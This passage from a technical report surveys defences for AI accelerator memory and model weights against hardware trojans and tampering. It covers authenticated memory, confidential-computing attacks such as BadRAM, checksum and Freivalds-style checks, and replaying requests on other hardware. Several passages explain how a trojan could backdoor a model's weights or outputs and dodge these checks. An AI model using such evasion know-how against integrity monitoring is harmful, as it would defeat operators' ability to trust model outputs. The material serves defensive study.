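One read could thus require five more. The third layer and everything above it total about 1.1 MB, so a cache can hold them and avoid most of the extra reads. A tree of hashes with only eight entries per line would need ten layers in memory.

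In *SecDDR*'s simulations of a four-core processor, the eight-entry tree slowed programs by 38.8%. The 64-entry tree was much faster but still significantly slowed programs that jump around in memory, such as those that analyze graphs. Products have generally avoided this slowdown. Intel's older SGX technology protected only about 96 MB against replay, and Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe TDX as having no replay protection for its memory.

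*SecDDR* has less overhead. A replay has to send old data over the bus, so SecDDR protects the tag during that transfer. The processor and the memory each count the transfers between them and derive the same random-looking string from the count and a shared key. On a read, the memory combines the stored tag with the string for that transfer, and the processor removes the string. If an attacker on the bus replays an old response, the processor removes the current string instead of the one used in that response, gets a wrong tag and rejects the block.

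An attacker could also prevent new data from overwriting the old. For example, a circuit on the module could redirect a write to another row, and a later read of the original row would return the old data with a valid tag. The memory guards against this with an encrypted checksum that covers the address of each write. If the attacker drops a write instead, the two counters no longer match and every later read fails.

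The write checksum has only 16 bits, so a forged one has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues justify this short length by how rarely natural errors occur, much as in the cluster example. At the worst error rate the memory standard allows, one channel would have an address or command error only every 11 days. An attacker who attempted forgeries at that rate would need 1,385 years for a 50% chance of success.

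In the simulations, *SecDDR* ran programs 18.8% faster on average than the 64-entry tree and within 1% of the speed of a system that only encrypts memory. The added logic raises a DDR4 module's power by less than 3%.

Unlike earlier designs, this one allows untrusted chips in the module. The security logic is in the chip that stores the tags, and if any data chip alters its share, the tag doesn't match. The tag chip must be trustworthy, or it could help to replay old data. Even a compromised tag chip could not forge new data, because the key that produces the tags never leaves the processor.

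HBM has no separate tag chip, because a whole block comes from one die. Putting the same logic in that die or the base die would protect data from the packager as it crosses the interposer, but the memory maker would be building the circuit meant to stop it from replaying old data. *InvisiMem*, an earlier design for stacked memory, has the same limitation because it trusts the logic layer and everything above it.

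### Why weights need less protection against replay

While a trained model stays loaded, the processor only reads its weights, so each address has one correct block and replaying that block returns the right weights. A replay can do harm only if it returns data stored at that address before the model was loaded.

If the processor chooses a new key whenever it loads a model, it can reject blocks that a trojan kept from an older model, because their tags will no longer match. The key has to change after any step that clears the memory. Otherwise the trojan could keep the cleared blocks, which are all zeros and have valid tags, and later return zeros in place of selected weights.

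Instead of changing the key, the processor can include a version number in each tag. One number is enough for the whole model, and it fits on the chip. Training normally updates every weight once per step, so the step count can serve as the version number.

In *MGX* (2020), the accelerator uses this regularity to calculate version numbers from its own state, so it stores none in memory and needs no integrity tree. Each tag covers a large object instead of one cache line. In tests with an open-source neural network accelerator, this design caused almost no slowdown or additional memory traffic. *GuardNN*, another secure accelerator design, relies on the same regularity. According to Lee and colleagues, the main remaining overhead in such designs is the cryptography itself.

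Intermediate results are harder to handle, because one layer writes them and the next may read them in different pieces. Suppose a layer writes its output as three strips, each with its own tag, and the next layer reads it as a grid of four tiles. To read a tile that overlaps two strips, the processor must fetch both strips in full to check their tags. Lee and colleagues report that choosing the pieces well improved speed by up to 33% on the same accelerator. Weights mostly avoid this problem, because software can lay them out in the order the chip will read them.

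A single tag for a whole 12-megabyte matrix would take only eight bytes, but the processor couldn't check it until the last block arrived, and would have to hold back the results until then. Tagging smaller pieces, such as 4,096 bytes each, shortens the wait and takes little extra storage.

### Attacks on encrypted server memory

Some secure servers encrypt memory without storing a tag. An attacker who changes an encrypted block can't choose what it decrypts to, but the processor can't detect that the result is noise. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note that changes to data in transit can likewise cause unnoticed errors.

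*BadRAM*, disclosed in December 2024, exploited such a system. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each customer's virtual machine and uses access rules to keep the host's software from overwriting it. The researchers altered the small chip that records a memory module's size, making the module appear twice as large as it was. Two addresses then led to the same cells, and the access rules guarded only one of them. The host could use the other to save encrypted blocks and put them back later.

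A tag tied to the address would have exposed those writes, because the controller would have computed the tag for the wrong address. AMD responded with firmware that checks for doubled addresses when the server starts. In 2025 researchers got around such checks with *Battering RAM*, a cheap circuit board between the module and the processor that created the doubled addresses after startup. A trojan inside a memory chip could also stay inactive until after startup, without the extra board.

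Another attack in 2025 only read the memory bus. Most server processors now use encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues had noted that this could leak information. Researchers from several universities placed a probe on a server's DDR5 bus and used these repetitions to recover secrets, including signing keys. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but announced no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

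The bus attack matters for integrity because someone who has the signing keys can produce a valid attestation report for a machine with its protections switched off.

### What current accelerators provide

NVIDIA and AMD both offer confidential computing, hardware features that protect a customer's programs and data from the server's operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this protection begins with data entering or leaving the chip. The customer's virtual machine and the GPU encrypt each message between them with AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag. Both ends count the messages, so a replayed message fails authentication.

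This helps at point A. The encrypted weights pass through a staging area in the host's memory and across PCI Express to the GPU, which checks the tag and decrypts them. A trojan in the host's motherboard or drive controller could no longer change them unnoticed on that part of the path. The decrypted weights then travel to the HBM without that tag.

The GPU then blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory. Descriptions of what happens inside that region disagree:

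- *CloakLM* (2026) reports that on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, access rules protect the HBM, but the weights are stored there unencrypted. It argues that encrypting every access would cost too much.
- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but credits the B100, an early Blackwell chip, with HBM encryption.
- *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counts GPU memory among the places where confidential computing protects the weights, without separating encryption from access control.

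NVIDIA's own documents are more consistent with *CloakLM*. According to the release notes for its confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose graphics memory is outside the processor's package, encrypts traffic to and from that memory. The entries for Hopper and the B200, which use HBM, make no such statement. The white paper promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as probes on PCI Express and DDR memory, but excludes sophisticated ones.

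The documents for the newest accelerators are less specific.

| Accelerator | What its maker states about protecting the accelerator's memory |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and B200 (HBM) | Blocks outside access; no encryption of HBM listed |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition (graphics memory) | Encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 (HBM4) | Protects "memory" and register states; method not given |
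| AMD MI455X in the Helios rack (HBM4) | "Memory encryption"; HBM not named |

The Rubin entry comes from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every bus across its GPUs and processors, but this could mean only the links between chips. AMD (2026) lists memory encryption for the Helios rack, and AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* mentions encrypted memory and interconnects. Either description could refer to the terabyte of DDR5 on each Helios tray's server processor instead of the HBM.

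According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, the links between GPUs can use AES-GCM, which adds an authentication tag to the data. Neither company's white paper describes a tag for data stored in HBM. Encryption alone would make it harder for a trojan in the stack to find particular weights and control how they change, but the controller would still rely on its error-correcting code to detect changes. A customer who needs a keyed check on stored weights can't currently assume that an accelerator's confidential mode includes one.

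Neither company designed these features to protect against a dishonest memory maker. NVIDIA's in-scope threats are software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, and rollback and replay attacks. A trojan built into the HBM would be inside the region the access rules treat as safe.

### Where the key stops helping

A MAC would expose new data that a trojan writes at points B and C, and the chance of detection would depend only on the tag's length. It would therefore protect an accelerator's owner against the memory maker, and against the packager if the tampering is on the interposer. Those companies could still make the memory fail, but the operator would see uncorrectable errors instead of running a changed model.

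The operator would not learn the cause from the tag, because a mismatch looks the same whether a bit flipped by accident or an attacker replayed a block, as Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out. The operator would still need the tests described earlier, such as moving the weights to another address. However, the encrypted form of the weights changes with the address and key, so a trojan that recognizes particular stored values might stop triggering after the move.

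At points A and D, a MAC is no better than a CRC, because the trojan acts before the controller computes the tag or after it checks the tag.

A trojan in the circuit that holds the key can defeat the check. It could leak the key through the timing of reads to a second trojan in the memory stack, or accept any block whose tag has a special value. It could also compute a fresh tag for altered weights and write both back to memory. Attestation wouldn't reveal the trojan, because the GPU's signed report covers its identity, firmware and settings, and a malicious circuit can leave all three unchanged. The signing circuit also comes from the company that designed the rest of the chip.

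Where the key is kept will matter more if controllers move into the HBM4 base die, as in the fourth design that Yogananda and Li modeled. A memory maker that also builds the base die would then hold the key meant to protect the weights from it. A chip designer that wants protection from its memory supplier would have to keep the key and the check on its own processor, even if the rest of the controller moves.

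## Checking weights and results from outside the memory path

A keyed tag protects weights only if the operator trusts the chip that holds the key. An operator who suspects the processor as well as the memory needs a reference from outside both, such as the file the developer released or a second machine running the same model. The operator can then compare the weights or the results computed from them.

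### Hashing the file and the memory

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing any byte changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes a model's hash, an operator can recompute it while loading the model to check whether the bytes read from the drive match the released ones. This covers only the drive and its controller, which are the very start of point A. According to *Evil from Within*, checks on the file miss a trojan that replaces weights inside the accelerator.

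An operator can go further by copying the weights back out of the accelerator's memory, hashing them on the host and comparing the hash with the file's. A PCI Express 5.0 link with sixteen lanes carries about 64 GB/s, so copying 288 GB takes about five seconds.

Comparing the weights with the released file detects tampering at point A and valid codewords that a trojan has written into the cells. Error correction misses both because it checks the data only against the check bits stored beside it.

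A matching hash proves only that these reads returned the right weights. The copy leaves the chip through the PCI Express interface and never enters the registers or the multipliers, so a trojan that alters only reads bound for the arithmetic units doesn't affect it. A trojan that waits for a certain input stays inactive during the copy. One in the memory stack could detect the copy by its address order, just as it could detect scrubbing.

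The GPU could hash the weights itself, which would take them further along their normal path, but the operator would then be relying on the suspect chip for the answer. Hashing also uses integer instructions, while GPUs do most matrix multiplication in separate circuits called tensor cores, so hashing wouldn't test those circuits. It can't check weights during training either, because it needs a fixed model.

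### Checksums that run with the model

*RADAR*, by Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), checks weights each time the processor fetches them from DRAM. It defends against an attack that finds the few bits that matter most to a network and flips them with Rowhammer. In eight-bit weights, these are usually the most significant bits. Ten such flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from about 70% to 0.18%.

The software divides each layer's weights into groups whose members lie far apart in memory. It uses a secret 16-bit key to choose which weights to reverse in sign, adds up each group, and keeps two bits of the sum as a signature. The bits record whether the sum divided by 128, and by 256, rounds down to an odd number. The clean signatures stay in on-chip memory for comparison.

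If the weights in a group add up to 300, then 128 fits into the sum twice, an even count, so the first check bit is 0. The second is 1 because 256 fits once, an odd count. Flipping a weight's top bit shifts the sum by 128, for example to 172. Then 128 fits once and 256 doesn't fit, so both check bits change. Two flips in opposite directions could cancel, so the scheme hides the grouping and the signs used in the sum from the attacker.

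In tests on ResNet-18, RADAR caught about 96% of bit flips. With groups of 512 weights, RADAR's signatures took 5.6 KB and the network ran 1.8% slower in a simulation. A 13-bit CRC for each group took 36.4 KB and slowed the network by almost 10%. When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero, which brought accuracy back to 60.7% after ten flips.

A trojan can make small weight changes that the signature usually misses. If one weight moves from 5 to 15, the sum goes from 300 to 310 and both signature bits stay the same. A shift of 10 changes the signature only when it carries the sum past a multiple of 128, which happens about 8% of the time.

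Li and colleagues consider an attacker who avoids the top bits. On a smaller network, the attacker needs about 30 flips in the next bit down to do the same damage as ten top-bit flips, and a third signature bit would catch them. The extra flips make a Rowhammer attack harder, but a trojan can change 30 weights with little more effort than ten. If it changed 30 weights in different groups by 20 each, all the changes would go undetected less than 1% of the time, compared with about half the time if it changed them by 3 each.

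RADAR also relies on safe on-chip memory, where it keeps the key and the signatures. Like a keyed tag, it therefore offers little protection against a trojan in the processor. The design doesn't scale easily either, since the signatures for 288 GB of eight-bit weights would fill about 140 MB, more than double the largest L2 cache mentioned earlier.

### Checking the products instead of the weights

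Another approach checks the results of the arithmetic. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying a weight matrix W by an input vector x to get outputs y = Wx. The check compares the sum of the outputs with the dot product of x and the column sums of W. The two should be equal because every weight in a column is multiplied by the same input. Huang and Abraham introduced checks of this kind in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance.

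For W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] and x = (1, 2), the outputs Wx are (4, 6), which add up to 10. The column sums of W are (2, 4), and their dot product with x, 2 × 1 + 4 × 2, is also 10. If a trojan changes the 3 to a 4 anywhere before the multiplier, the outputs become (4, 8) and add up to 12 instead of 10.

The plain sum misses changes that cancel within a column. A check that Freivalds published in 1977 can detect these changes by multiplying each output by a random number before adding. With the random numbers 1 and 3, the reference is the first row of W plus three times the second, or (2, 10), and multiplying it by x gives 22.

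| W that the multiplier receives | Outputs | Plain sum (should be 10) | First output + 3 × second (should be 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, 1], [0, 3]], unchanged | (4, 6) | 10 | 22 |
| [[2, 1], [0, 4]] | (4, 8) | 12 | 28 |
| [[2, 2], [0, 2]] | (6, 4) | 10 | 18 |

If the random numbers come from a set of 65,536 values and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong result passes at most 1 time in 65,536, whatever the errors are. The random numbers must stay secret until the accelerator has delivered its outputs. A trojan that knew them could add 3 to the first output and subtract 1 from the second, and the weighted sum would still be 22.

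Preparing the reference takes as many multiplications as the product, but the operator prepares it only once because the weights don't change while the model runs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each later check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the product.

### Rounding

The example uses whole numbers, but many models run in formats such as bfloat16, which round the results. The two ways of computing the sum then differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the conflict in setting this tolerance, which must be larger than the rounding error but smaller than the errors that matter.

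The standard formula for the tolerance holds only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, reports that with 4,096 terms this product is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers and about 32 for bfloat16. Khosla therefore measured the rounding error in 20,000 clean multiplications and set a tolerance that should give one false alarm in a million. At that tolerance, the check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent bits of the outputs, 78% of sign flips, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

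A single changed weight is even harder to detect. In Khosla's test, the tolerance for the sum of one row of outputs is about 13. The matrices hold random numbers between −1 and 1, so replacing one weight with any other number in that range changes the sum by at most 2, which the check can't distinguish from rounding error.

Some designs, such as *ReaLM* (2025), deliberately tolerate errors that a language model can absorb. This avoids needless recomputation but gives a trojan's designer more room to tamper undetected. Khosla also cites a 2025 study of real hardware by Ma and colleagues, in which checksums with 32-bit numbers missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines.

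Checks on integer arithmetic don't need the tolerance. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* presents SProbe, which applies Freivalds' check to models with eight-bit integer weights. On an H100, it caught all 560 error patterns the researchers injected, including some they designed to defeat ordinary checksums. The check took 49% as long as the multiplication for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, and 11% as long for matrices four times as wide. In a medical language model, it cut throughput by 30%.

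### Where the reference comes from

Suppose the accelerator computes the column sums itself, from the weights in its own memory. After the weight changes from 3 to 4, the sums are (2, 5), and multiplying them by x gives 12. The altered outputs also add up to 12, so the check passes.

SProbe rereads the weights from HBM and assumes that error correction has kept them correct. It would catch a trojan that alters weights only on their way into the tensor cores, because its own reads take a different route. But if the stored weights are wrong, the product and the reference are wrong in the same way, so SProbe would miss the tampering.

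A memory hash would fill part of that gap, because it checks the stored weights against the file, while SProbe checks the results against the stored weights. A trojan that altered every read except those of the copy would still pass both checks. SProbe can run faster by reusing its random numbers, which is harmless when faults are accidental but risky if a trojan in the same chip can read them.

Putting the reference and the comparison on other hardware is safer. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) let an untrusted GPU do the matrix multiplications and checked them in a protected area of an Intel processor. The protected area prepared the reference from the clean weights and kept the random numbers used in the check secret. For VGG16, an image classifier, it had to store 36 MB instead of 550 MB of weights. The system was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network in the protected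 area.

Preparing the reference requires the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a cryptographic commitment, which fixes secret weights without revealing them, doesn't give an auditor enough to run Freivalds' check. An operator who holds the model can still run it, but customers of a closed model can't.

*Maverick*, by Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to large language models. The server runs the model with its weights rounded to integers and sends the client the result of every matrix multiplication. The client checks these and computes the remaining steps itself. A laptop without a separate graphics card checked 7 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it couldn't run. The rounding changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by 0.2%.

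The check uses an error-correcting code. If the client tested only 100 of 4,096 outputs at random, it would find a single wrong one about 2% of the time. The client therefore encodes the outputs first, which spreads a single error over many positions, so a few random samples are likely to hit it. The client picks new positions each time, so it has no long-term secret to protect. Merbaum and colleagues note that Slalom's reused secret leaks over repeated queries.

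An operator could put a modest trusted machine next to a suspect accelerator in the same way. A change at any of the four points would then have to pass a check that the accelerator's makers don't control. But the trusted machine has to compute steps such as attention for every token, so a service with thousands of simultaneous users would need a lot of trusted hardware to keep up.

Cryptographic proofs shift most of the work to the accelerator, which must prove that its output follows from the right weights. They are still slow. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of Llama 4 after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and another 21 seconds to verify the proof. *Sable* (2026) proves language model results exactly, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.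 For now, proofs are better suited to occasional audits.

### Replaying requests on other hardware

An operator can also rerun some of the accelerator's requests on a second machine with a clean copy of the model and compare the results. This covers all four tampering points, as well as trojans that change the network's results without changing its weights.

Healthy machines don't always produce identical results, though. Adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the GPU, the software and the number of requests in a batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the program always chose the most likely token.

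Their own method gives both machines the same random seed for choosing tokens. The second machine takes the finished answer and computes which token it would have chosen at each position, given the preceding text. More than 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, a score measures how much higher the second machine rated its own choice, and the operator averages the scores over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect a model running on 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixing NVIDIA A100 and H200 GPUs increased the natural differences and made the smallest changes hard to detect for one model.

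Averaging token scores works well for faults that slightly affect every token. A backdoor might change only a few tokens in one answer, and an average over thousands would hide them. Checking the largest single token score should work better for backdoors like this, since a forced token is likely to be one the clean model would almost never choose.

Exact comparison is possible under stricter conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that NVIDIA GPUs of the same model give bit-for-bit identical results if the software, the network's number format and the batch size also match. This held for A100s rented from two cloud companies. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

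Comparing results from two identical GPUs is a poor way to detect a trojan built into every chip of that design, because the trojan would act on both GPUs and the results would match. The comparison would still expose a trojan present in only one production batch, or one that an attacker has activated on only one of the machines.

To avoid using the same hardware as the accelerator, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. For Qwen3 4B, a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million numbers captured from an attention block. An operator could therefore check a GPU's results exactly on another company's chip. But the program relies on tables that Cankaya measured on real GPUs, so it would reproduce any errors a trojan introduced into those measurements.

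### Which requests to replay

How soon a replay exposes a trojan depends on how often the trojan acts. The trojan in *Evil from Within* swaps its 30 weights whenever the target model runs, whatever the image. The model's answers to ordinary images mostly stay the same, but the scores behind them shift, so comparing the scores exactly would probably expose the trojan on the first replayed request.

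Cankaya suggests storing a hash of one late result, such as the output of the last layer for the last token. This hash would not detect a trojan that altered only the final step, which turns that output into a score for each possible token. Hashing the scores themselves would cover this step too.

Replaying a sample of requests can miss a trojan that acts only on rare inputs. If a share p of requests is affected and the operator replays k requests at random, the chance of including at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 requests, this is about 96% when one request in 1,000 is affected. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that replaying that many on CPUs would occupy about three large server processors for a day, or at least thirty if they also have to imitate a GPU.

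The chance of detection is much lower for a targeted attack. Cankaya says OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. At 6,000 tokens per request, that is about 330 million requests. If a trojan acted on ten of them each day, a daily sample of 3,200 would include one about once every 28 years.

Replaying everything would remove this weakness but would need roughly 70 to 85% as much computing as the original work. Reading a finished answer is three to five times faster than generating it, but the second machine also has to process the prompts, which make up nine tenths of the tokens in OpenRouter's traffic.

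A cheaper option is to store every request with its seed and batch size, and replay only the most important ones, such as those behind large payments or changes to important software. If something goes wrong, the operator can replay the requests involved on a clean machine and check whether the answers match. A mismatch would still need investigation, because a software bug or a wrong setting can also cause one.

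| Check | Tampering points covered | Cost | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | Only the drive, at the start of A | Negligible | The host that computes the hash |
| Hash of weights copied back from GPU memory | A and B, and C if the trojan also alters the copy | Seconds per check | The host, and that the trojan treats the copy like other reads |
| RADAR | Large changes at A, B and C | 1.8% more time on ResNet-18 | The processor, which holds the key and signatures |
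| SProbe | D, where only the multipliers receive the altered weights | 11 to 49% of multiplication time | The memory path and the circuits that run the check |
| Product check on other hardware | A to D | Few multiplications, but results must leave the accelerator | The checking machine and its clean weights |
| Replay on other hardware | A to D, for the replayed requests only | Up to about 85% of the original computing | The second machine, its clean weights and the stored requests |
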